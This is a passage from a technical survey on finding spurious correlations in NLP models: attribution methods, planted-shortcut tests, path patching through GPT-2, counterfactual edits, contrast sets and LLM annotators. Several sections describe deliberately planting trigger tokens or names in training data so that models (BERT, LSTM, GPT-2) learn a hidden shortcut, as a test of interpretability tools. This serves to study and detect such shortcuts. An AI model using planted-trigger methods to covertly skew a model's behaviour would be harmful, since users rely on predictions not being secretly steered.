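LIME needs only the model's predictions, not its gradients or other internals. It makes many copies of a text, hides a random selection of tokens in each, and records the model's predictions. It then fits a linear model that predicts these outputs from which tokens were visible, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each token's coefficient is its score. If hiding "Spielberg" regularly lowers the probability of "positive", the name receives a high positive coefficient.

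These methods can disagree as much as attention and gradients do. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review that mentions "eastwood". For the same BERT model, the L2 norm of the gradient ranked the name as the most important token, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model uses actors' names couldn't tell from these rankings whether it does.

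### Planting a shortcut

One fair test of a method is to plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and then check whether the method finds it. Comparing scores from different methods can't show which one is right. Agreement with human judgement can't either, because a model may use words that no person would.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attention on 12,000 beer reviews. They replaced the labels with random ones, so that nothing in the original text could predict them. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with one attention layer reached more than 97% accuracy on new reviews, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of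 the attention. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3%, far below the nearly 100% that Zhou and colleagues expected of a faithful score.

In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. Those in the other half were all the same article, chosen at random. In one version of this dataset, the informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points between runs. One trained model put all its attention on the informative articles, but other runs on the same data did not. A developer who trained a single model might therefore get a perfect explanation or a useless one, without being able to tell which.

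This result is less encouraging than the one from the diabetes records. The articles completely determined the label, but their attention weights hardly stood out. The recurrent network may have copied information from the articles into the representations of neighbouring words, as Serrano and Smith's results suggest. In that case, the weights may correctly show where the model reads the information without showing which words it came from.

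Bastings and colleagues carried out a broader test of attribution methods with BERT and an LSTM. They used SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and planted three types of shortcut made of new tokens:

- a single token that determines the label;
- a token that determines the label only if a second special token is also present;
- a pair of tokens whose order determines the label.

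The last two imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little by itself. To plant a shortcut, they copied enough examples to make the dataset 20% larger, inserted the tokens at random positions in the copies and set the labels according to the rule. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that neither token alone predicted it.

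They used a test set in which only the planted tokens predicted the label to confirm that the models relied on the shortcuts. Models trained on the modified data scored at least 99.7%, and those trained on the original data scored 50%. The researchers then measured what share of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top, meaning first for a single token and in the first two places for a pair. The table gives this share for SST-2, IMDb and the toxicity data, in that order.

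| Method and model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient, L2 norm, BERT | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| gradient, mean, BERT | 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 | 0.44, 0.38, 0.45 | 0.42, 0.41, 0.44 |
| integrated gradients, zero baseline, BERT | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| integrated gradients, mask token as baseline, BERT | 0.71, 0.99, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
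| LIME, 3,000 copies, BERT | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |
| gradient, L2 norm, LSTM | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |

For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient scored 0.99 or more in seven of the nine cases. Taking the mean of the same gradients instead of the L2 norm reduced the scores to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative components cancel. Integrated gradients, the more sophisticated method, scored between 0.29 and 0.59 with a zero baseline. Using the mask token as the baseline mostly helped, but raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

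The best method for BERT did much worse on the LSTM. A score near 0.5 for a two-token shortcut suggests that the method typically finds one token and misses the other. For the token-in-context shortcut in the toxicity data, a reader would have to go through 26 tokens on average to find both. LIME was less accurate than the L2 norm on BERT but more consistent across the two models. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend the L2 norm for BERT and simple combinations of words, but not as a general solution. Each score comes from a single training run, and the planted tokens were completely reliable clues, which real shortcuts seldom are.

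Those tests did not include attention. Wang and colleagues compared attention with only one attribution method, integrated gradients, and the two did about equally well. Given the test results, this is weak evidence in favor of attention, because integrated gradients can be a weak method for BERT, depending on the baseline. The L2 norm would have been a more demanding comparison.

### When the user doesn't know what to look for

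A planted-shortcut test can show that a method ranks the right token first, but the researchers already know which token that is. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know the shortcut. They used only images, specifically X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the artifact to images from other classes changed its prediction to the planted class more than 85% of the time.

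The study compared heatmaps, which show the importance of each pixel, using a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak and more than 0.75 as high. For hand X-rays with a tag, heatmaps from the defective model, which relies on the tag, scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A user who already suspects that a model relies on the tag can therefore confirm it. But heatmaps from a normal model, which ignores the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so the methods could raise a false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed when a model used the blur.

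To imitate a user who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues gave both models images without it. They conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal the defect in this situation, but their figures are less clear. For three of the four heatmap methods, the two models' heatmaps for hand X-rays did differ, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own scale. It remains unclear whether a person could recognise the difference as a sign of a defect.

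They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend models that classify dog breeds for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who had not been told about possible artifacts, the median rating of the defective model was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without any. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who knew about the artifacts, the median was below 3 only with TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names. With heatmaps, it stayed at 3.

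Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain the necessary information even if people can't see it. They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal models on simple images of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type, then tested whether it could tell from a single explanation if one of the remaining 60 models was defective. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the explanations contain no usable information.

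With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the accuracy was 72% to 83% on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, it was still at least 98% for images that neither contained the artifact nor belonged to the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person. They used many models of each type, so the differences can't come only from random variation between training runs.

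But the result doesn't solve the practical problem, because the classifier had seen explanations from 70 models with the same defect, and a developer facing an unknown shortcut has no such examples. The two findings are compatible because an explanation can contain information that people can't find unless they know what to look for.

It is unclear how far either finding applies to text. A highlighted name is easier to notice than a change in the background of an X-ray. But word overlap and text length aren't located in any single token, so they may be as hard to recognise in a list of highlighted words as the blur was in a heatmap.

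### Following an actor's name through GPT-2

The methods above assign importance to tokens but don't show how a token changes the prediction. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced how a planted name changes the prediction of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of two-sentence extracts from IMDb reviews in which a program can replace the actors' names. They planted a "good" actor, such as Morgan Freeman, in positive reviews and a "bad" actor, such as Adam Sandler, in negative ones. Each test review exists in three versions, with the original name, the good actor or the bad actor.

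In the main experiments, the planted names appeared in 72 of 24,862 training reviews, or 0.3%. (The paper misprints this as 0.03% in one place.) Accuracy on positive reviews still fell from 84.1% to 54.3% when the bad actor replaced the original one, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% when the good actor did. Eshuijs and colleagues average the two losses to measure the shortcut's effect, which was 33 percentage points. When the names appeared in 1% of the reviews, the model misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name. A name that appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

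GPT-2 processes a text from left to right and predicts the next token. The prompt ends with a request for the label, "A" for negative or "B" for positive, so the vector at the last position determines the answer. Each attention head and each of the other processing blocks, called MLPs, adds its own vector z to the running total. Eshuijs and colleagues measure how far such a contribution favours one label over the other with the logit difference

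LD(z) = z · (W[A] − W[B])

where W[A] and W[B] are the vectors that the output layer uses to score the two labels.

To find the parts of the model responsible for the shortcut, they used path patching, which compares three runs of the model. The first run processes a positive review containing the bad actor's name. The second processes the same review with a neutral name of the same length and stores the contribution of every head and MLP. The third repeats the first but replaces one contribution with the one stored from the second run. If the logit difference changes a lot, that part helps to carry the effect of the name. Path patching changes the model's computation and measures the effect, unlike comparing attention weights with other scores.

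One head in a late layer had the largest direct effect, and two others had smaller effects. Eshuijs and colleagues call these three label heads. The main head attended more to the bad actor's name than to random names, and its output moved the prediction further towards "negative". A second round of patching showed that, of the earlier parts of the model, the first MLP had the most important influence on the label heads. Probably, early MLPs add information to the name's vector and the label heads then copy a verdict from it to the last position. The model thus forms part of its answer from the name alone.

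This path explains much, but not all, of the shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on reviews with a random name and inserted only this path's contributions from a run with the bad actor's name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the bad actor's name was in the text.

Their attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), uses the same idea to score tokens. It first selects the heads H whose output at the last position has a large logit difference. The score of token i is

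HTA(i) = Σ over heads in H of [ a(T, i) · LD(xᵢ · W_VO) ]

Here a(T, i) is the attention weight that the last position T gives to token i, xᵢ is the token's vector just before the head's layer, and W_VO is the matrix the head uses to transform what it copies. Attention weights alone leave out the second factor, the logit difference of the copied information. In an invented example, a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a comma and 0.2 to "Sandler", and the logit differences are 0.1 and 3. The scores are then 0.06 for the comma and 0.6 for the name, which reverses their ranking by attention weight.

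Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews, each in one version with the bad actor's name and another with a random name. A good method should score the bad actor's name higher. HTA and LIME were about equally good at ranking it above the random name, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold without knowing the shortcut. It also needs only one run of the model per text, while LIME needs a thousand or more. The comparison doesn't include the L2 norm of the gradient, the best method for BERT in Bastings and colleagues' test. It also doesn't include attention weights on their own, so it doesn't show how much the second factor adds.

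In reviews without planted names, HTA also highlighted a rating of "4/10", which LIME and integrated gradients gave very little weight. In another review, HTA scored the last token of "Tarantino" highest, and the name may be a natural shortcut. But in one review it scored "director" highest, while LIME scored "terrible" highest.

Switching off the selected heads reduced the shortcut's average effect from 30 to 6 points, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The remaining effect was less than one point for the bad actor on positive reviews, but still 11 points for the good actor on negative ones. Other heads in later layers can also compensate for those that a developer switches off.

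This evidence all comes from one small model and actors' names in short film reviews. When the planted name was rarer, more parts of the model were involved, and the most important head no longer distinguished that name from random ones. HTA may therefore work worst on the faint correlations that are hardest to find by other means. It also identifies only the position a head copies label information from. If GPT-2 processes a whole sentence properly and stores the result at the full stop, HTA will give the full stop a high score even though the model has not used punctuation as a shortcut.

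## What do human-annotated examples add?

Word counts and attention weights flag both "wonderful" and "Spielberg", so someone who knows the task has to decide which word is spurious. Annotators can label the words directly. They can also rewrite texts until the label changes, which shows what they consider relevant without asking them to define it. Researchers have also used reading times to infer what matters to readers, and have shown people the training examples behind a model's mistakes.

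### Labelling a few hundred words

To find words that predict the label, Wang and Culotta trained a simple classifier on each of four datasets and kept the 270 to 366 words with the largest coefficients in each. Two annotators then labelled some of these words as spurious or genuine and agreed on 96% of them. For Kindle reviews and tweets, they considered more than half of the labelled words spurious.

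| Dataset | Spurious words | Genuine words | AUC, same dataset | AUC, trained on the other dataset for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| tweets | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

The last two columns concern a second classifier, which learns from the labelled words to predict whether other words are spurious. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that this classifier ranks a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one, and guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

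### The nearest sentence without the word

The second classifier needs information about each word that carries over to words it has never seen. Wang and Culotta borrowed matching from medical and social research, where it compares people who received a treatment with similar people who did not, and they used the word as the treatment.

For each sentence s that contains a word w, the program takes up to five words on either side of w and uses BERT to turn this context into a vector. It then looks for the most similar context in a sentence s* that doesn't contain w. With labels of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the word's average treatment effect over its N sentences is

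τ(w) = (1/N) · Σ (y_s − y_s*)

For example, the program matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. This pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2. It also matched "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin". Both sentences are positive, so the pair contributes 1 − 1 = 0. If most pairs for a word have opposite labels, like the first, the word probably matters to the label.

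The method depends on finding good matches. If no context is similar, s* is little better than a random sentence, and in a balanced dataset the labels of random sentences average zero. τ is then the average label of the sentences that contain the word. A director's name that occurs in 18 positive sentences and two negative ones would get a treatment effect of about 0.8 without affecting any label. "Spielberg", "enjoyable" and six other example words all had effects of similar size. Genuine words had closer matches than spurious ones, perhaps because praise and blame often occur in stock phrases.

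Even a close match can be misleading. The phrase "it's rare to see a movie that" contains nothing negative, so whatever made the sentence negative probably came later, outside the five-word window.

Wang and Culotta therefore gave the second classifier several features, including the treatment effect, the word's original coefficient and measures of how similar the matches are. For film reviews, the average similarity received a weight of 1.3 and the treatment effect 0.8. The classifier performed worse with treatment effects alone.

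Because the features describe the matches rather than the word itself, the classifier can transfer to another dataset. After training on words from Kindle reviews, it classified "spielberg", "culture" and "cinema" in film reviews as probably spurious, and "refreshing" and "wonderful" as probably genuine. Scores of 0.70 to 0.74 are high enough for choosing which words a person should check first, but too low for deleting words without a check.

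The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which dataset did worse with transfer. According to the text, performance on tweets was 6% worse because of their low quality. In the table, performance rose 5.8 points on tweets and fell 9.7 points on Wikipedia comments. With only 117 labelled words, the standard error for tweets is about 5 points, so the change for tweets could be due to chance.

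### What happened when the words were removed

Wang and Culotta then removed words from the original classifiers, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They tested the classifiers separately on sentences where a spurious word points to the wrong label, such as negative sentences with "Spielberg", and on sentences where it points to the right one. Scores on the first group rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and Wikipedia comments and up to 30 for Kindle reviews and tweets. Scores on the second group fell by about 20 points in both sentiment datasets. The second group was larger in those datasets, so the overall score gradually declined.

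The gain doesn't show that the removed words were spurious, because removing a genuine sentiment word like "wonderful" would also help with negative sentences that contain it. The annotators' labels determined which sentences belonged to which group, so the experiment measures how well the program does what the annotators wanted.

How a model should treat a word may depend on context. Wang and Culotta point out that "joke" is positive in a sentence about someone who tells funny jokes and negative in "This movie is a joke". They raise this as a problem for ready-made lists of sentiment words, but their own annotators also gave each word a single label. The annotators judged only the words they were shown, so this procedure could not reveal spurious correlations with text length or word overlap.

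### Rewriting a review until its label changes

Annotators who edit whole texts don't have to judge each word separately. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa. Workers had to keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some replaced adjectives, while others suggested sarcasm with quotation marks or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". For SNLI, workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, and three other workers checked every pair. A review took about five minutes and an SNLI sentence about four. The whole project cost $10,778.

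The edits work by balancing the data. If an editor turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one, "horror" probably stays, so it occurs once with each label. A linear classifier trained on the original reviews relied on words such as "horror", "romantic" and "minutes". After training on originals and revisions together, these words no longer predicted the label. Comparing the two classifiers therefore gives a list of suspicious words without anyone having to label individual words.

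| Training data | Linear model: original, revised reviews | BERT: original, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0%, 51.0% | 87.4%, 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1%, 54.3% | 90.2%, 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their revisions | 83.7%, 87.3% | 88.5%, 95.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8%, 60.9% | 93.2%, 88.3% |

The linear model trained on 1,700 original reviews was no better than guessing on revised ones. BERT lost only about five points, and Kaushik and colleagues think this may be because it was pretrained on much more text. They also deleted the passages that editors had changed and trained models on the remaining text. Although that text fits either label, a linear model still reached 57.8% accuracy on complete reviews, while BERT was at chance.

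Good results on revised reviews may partly reflect the editors' own habits, since BERT could tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. Tests on other sources are better evidence. BERT trained on the combined data scored higher than BERT trained on 3,400 originals, by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp reviews.

For SNLI, the edits made it harder to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. A hypothesis-only network trained on 8,300 unrevised pairs scored 60.2% on the original test pairs. Trained on the same number of pairs, most of them revised, it scored 44.0%, compared with 34.7% for always guessing the most common label.

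Editors agreed much less than the annotators who labelled words. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and divided the number of positions that both changed by the number that at least one changed. The average overlap was 25.5%, and for the longest reviews it was 16.2%. There are many ways to reverse a review, so two editors can make different changes without either being wrong, and a word that one editor left alone may still be relevant.

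### The features that editors leave alone

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example in which the premise is about a lady with two children who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number occurs equally often with both labels, and a model learns to ignore it even though changing it can also change the label.

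They illustrate the risk with a linear model. Each feature is a number that averages +μ for one label and −μ for the other, with random noise of variance 1. The squared averages add up to 1 for the relevant features and to 1 for the spurious ones. Let a be the part of the relevant total that belongs to the features that editors change. The error is the mean squared difference from the predictions of an ideal model that uses only the relevant features, on test data where the spurious ones carry no information:

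error without edits = 1/6

error with edits = 1/2 − a / (1 + a)

If the editors change every relevant feature, a is 1 and the error disappears. If a is below one half, the edits do more harm than good, because the model discards the untouched relevant features along with the spurious ones. (The paper puts this threshold at 0.767. That figure follows if a² replaces a in the numerator of the second formula, which looks like a slip. The argument survives, but partial editing does harm in fewer cases than the paper suggests.)

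Joshi and He found the same effect in Kaushik's SNLI data. They sorted the edits by type, trained RoBERTa on one type at a time and tested it on other types. Every training set had 1,400 pairs, and they averaged the results over five runs.

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
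| edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| edits that replace phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Models trained on examples edited by inserting words did well on other insertions but scored 14 points lower on negation than models trained on ordinary data. Mixing more types of edit improved accuracy on MultiNLI even when the number of examples stayed the same. Collecting more edits helped less than collecting more ordinary pairs, presumably because editors kept making the same kinds of change.

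*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) had already compared the full set of 8,300 original and edited pairs with 8,300 ordinary ones. RoBERTa did about equally well on MultiNLI after training on either set. The edited data contained 42,500 different four-word sequences and the ordinary data 60,200, so the model saw less varied language per pair in the edited data.

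The edits even strengthened one of the best-known spurious correlations in SNLI, between negation words and the contradiction label. Contradiction was already the most common label among hypotheses with a negation word, and Joshi and He found that the edits increased its share. When asked to create a contradiction, editors apparently often added a negation, as SNLI's first writers had. Training on edited data gave 55.7% accuracy on MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, compared with 63.3% for training on ordinary data. The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment.

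The good results for film reviews are compatible with the poor ones for NLI because the two tasks require different amounts of editing. A review contains many expressions of opinion, and an editor has to change most of them to reverse its sentiment. An NLI hypothesis is one short sentence, and changing one word is usually enough to change the label.

### Edited texts as a test

Edits by experts are more useful for testing a model than for training it. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers to edit test examples from a dataset they knew well and, in most cases, had created. The edits were small but usually changed the right answer. The paper calls an original and its variants a contrast set. The researchers did this for ten datasets without looking at any model's predictions, so that the edits wouldn't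 target one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes each. At that rate, 1,000 examples take 17 to 50 hours.

On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited reviews. People found the two sets about equally hard, scoring 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews.

The clearest case of a shortcut came from a program that analyses sentence structure and scored 95.7% on a standard test. In the original sentence "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program was right for 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited sentences, but it got both versions right only 17.3% of the time. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, that figure would be about 30%.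 The program must often have given the same answer for both versions, so Gardner and colleagues conclude that it relied on the verb, the noun and the preposition and mostly ignored the rest of the phrase.

Contrast sets test the model's behaviour, which labels for words do not. But Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model hasn't learned the task near that example, but a model that passes might still fail on an edit nobody tried. Experts choose their edits from a list of phenomena they consider important, so they are unlikely to test for a pattern they don't expect.

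### Does reading time identify genuine words?

Annotators might not need to make explicit judgements if the words they look at longest are the relevant ones. Ren and Xiong used simulated reading times for this purpose because recording eye movements is expensive. If m is a word's score from the model's attention and r its score from reading time, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, then

shortcut score = (m − r) / m

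A word with m = 0.8 and r = 0.2 scores 0.75, and a word on which model and reader agree scores zero.

Their masking experiment casts doubt on the assumption behind the formula. If long reading times picked out the genuine words, masking the words that reading time linked most strongly with a label should have hurt the model. Instead, it raised accuracy on HANS by 2.5 points, compared with 3 points when the model's attention supplied the score. The simulation also receives only the text, so it can't account for the question a reader is trying to answer.

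The full method, which also trains the model's attention to resemble the reading times, reached 70.1% on HANS. It reached 68.9% without this attention training and 66.3% without the comparison that separates spurious from genuine words. The comparison therefore seems useful, but the experiments don't show what measured eye movements would add.

### Showing people the training examples

Annotators can also start from a model's mistakes and work backwards. Instance attribution estimates which training examples contributed most to a prediction. One way is to approximate how the prediction would change if a given example had more weight in training. Annotators then look for what the influential examples have in common.

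That can be hard if the examples are long. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) therefore also highlights the words in each training example that account for its influence. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "yo! that's sick" as toxic. Highlighting the exclamation mark in the training example "shut up!" suggests that the model treats exclamation marks as a sign of toxicity.

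Highlighting words in influential training examples can reveal patterns that highlighting the test text can't. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so highlighting words in the test text reveals little about overlap. Training examples contain both words that the premise and hypothesis share and words that they don't. With the best version of the method, the top word in an influential example was shared in 80.9% of cases, compared with 16.7% for random words.

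Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found patterns they hadn't known about. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the influential examples for a question such as "Is X the same as Y?" tended to have the same form. Changing the wording to "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but it reversed only 23%. In a collection of tweets, the method highlighted "white" and several punctuation marks. Masking "white" changed 33.3% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for masking a random word.

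The researchers tested the method on nine graduate students who worked on language or machine learning. They planted certain adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews as clues to the label. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews per task and could try out new texts on the model. The students found 3.7% of the planted words when they saw only influential training examples, and mostly gave up early. They found 31.6% when words were highlighted in the test review, and 47.0% when words were highlighted in the training examples.

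Even the best method left more than half of the planted words undiscovered, although the students knew that they were looking for words linked to sentiment. The difference between 31.6% and 47.0% is also uncertain, because nine people took part and methods were paired with types of word at random. The method works only with test examples on which the shortcut leads to mistakes, and these are hard to collect for a shortcut that nobody suspects.

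### Annotators leave their own traces

People who write examples may add correlations to the data while others are trying to remove them. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied the habits of individual writers in MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few people wrote most of the examples, especially in the multiple-choice datasets, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

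When Geva and colleagues gave BERT the identity of each example's writer, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be chance. BERT could also identify the writers who contributed the most examples from the text alone. The F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five in CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 for MultiNLI.

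BERT was then tested on examples by writers whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size for all five groups of writers who had written fewer examples, though each test set had only about 40 to 130 questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half the groups.

A model may do worse on some writers' examples because those examples are harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of one productive writer's examples from the test set to the training set. In both question-answering datasets, accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had lacked training on the writer's habits. Accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed, which suggests that the differences between writers there came from difficulty.

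"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" (Geva et al., 2019) recommends testing models on examples written by people who wrote none of the training examples. This can show whether a model relies on the habits of individual writers, but not whether it relies on habits that most writers share, such as using "never" to make a contradiction.

### Can language models replace the annotators?

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tested whether language models can do this annotation more cheaply. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and skilled people marked passages in texts, such as translation errors and propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with the people, but made errors at a similar rate to skilled crowdworkers.

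How closely models agree with human annotators depends on the task. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether selected passages justified a prediction about a human rights case. Their agreement with a legal expert was usually only fair, with a κ of 0.2 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison covered 30 documents, too few for a reliable figure. On easier material, *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to check whether explanations of persuasive images were grounded in the images. People also accepted 238 of the 247 explanations that the model accepted, but the model rejected 33 that most people accepted. The model cost about $0.017 per explanation, compared with an estimated $0.60 for three people.

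An annotator that imitates people well shows what a person would have used to classify a text, which may be quite different from what the classifier used. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) compared explanations for the diagnostic codes that a classifier assigns to hospital records. The passages chosen by a language model were closest to those chosen by people, while the classifier's own explanations were far from both.

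Having people check a model's annotations isn't a complete safeguard. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), arguments written by language models shifted people's ratings of how plausible an answer was. An annotator may likewise be more inclined to accept that "Spielberg" signals praise after reading a model's fluent explanation.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a statistical test for when replacing human annotators with a model is justified. For each annotator, it checks whether the model agrees with the other annotators about as well as that person does, allowing for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the test to datasets in which different people label different examples, and often needs only about 100 examples.

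Both tests use human annotators as the standard, and *AltRA-Test* acknowledges that it can't detect errors the model shares with them. This is a serious limitation in a search for spurious correlations, where shared errors are common. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models often rely on surface cues when labeling hate speech or sarcasm. If people and a language model both mark harmless comments as toxic for mentioning a particular ethnic group, the model will pass the test and the correlation will stay in the data.

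## Does a model use the correlations in its training data?

A model may or may not use a correlation in its training data. GPT-2 used the one that Eshuijs and colleagues created by planting actors' names in a small share of its training reviews. But a model that can compare two sentences may gain little from the word "never", and in that case deleting the word fixes nothing. The question became pressing after 2018, when hypothesis-only classifiers did so well on SNLI that researchers often attributed the success of full models to the same clues. Checking that explanation requires testing the full models. The tests below are ordered from weaker to stronger evidence, followed by two studies that found less reliance than expected.

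### One word at a time

The simplest test is to give a trained model a single word and nothing else. Gardner and colleagues did this with ALBERT trained on SNLI and RoBERTa trained on RTE, a much smaller NLI dataset. They assigned each word with at least 20 occurrences to the label for which it has the highest z, then took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest for each label. They gave the model each word twice, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. If the model did not use the correlations, it should have given the label about the same probability for both groups of words.

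On SNLI, high-z words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral, compared with low-z words. On RTE, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues think this is because RTE has about a hundredth as much data as SNLI. This is plausible because z grows with the number of occurrences, but the models used for the two datasets also differ.

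An average over 50 words doesn't show whether "to" and "for" had any effect, or whether a few words like "sleeping" account for most of the average. Gardner and colleagues also concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural, but they used them because swapping words in real sentences would have made most of the sentences nonsense. A model given only "sleeping" has no other information to use. The probe therefore shows that training left the model with a default guess, but not that the guess affects its predictions when the input contains both sentences.

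### Influential words that are also frequent clues

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked at real examples instead. They scored the words of each training example with integrated gradients. They also ranked all words by their local mutual information (LMI) with each label and called the top 5% the head. They counted an example as shortcut learning if its highest-attribution words included one from the head.

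For BERT on MultiNLI, the top word was in the head in 25.3% of examples, at least one of the top two in 51.3%, and at least one of the top three in 66.0%. For FEVER, the figures were 10.8%, 26.9% and 31.4%.

Du and colleagues don't report how often a random word would be in the head. It could be often, because the head consists mostly of very common items: function words, negations, punctuation and numbers. Under Zipf's law, the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common 5% of a 50,000-word vocabulary then make up about 74% of all text. If each of these words is in the head for one of MultiNLI's three labels, a random word from an example has a 25% chance of being in the head for the example's label, and three random words have a 57% chance of including at least one such word. These rough estimates are close enough to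 the observed 25.3% and 66.0% that the observed figures alone don't show a preference for words in the head.

The attribution scores may not show which input words the model relies on. Du and colleagues put an LSTM on top of BERT and computed the scores only for the LSTM, starting from BERT's output. By then, each word's vector contains information from the other words, as it does in last-layer attention. In 76% to 96% of MultiNLI examples, depending on the label, the highest-scoring word was in the hypothesis. They read this as a sign that the model relies on one of the two sentences, but the vector of a hypothesis word may already contain the result of comparing it with the premise.

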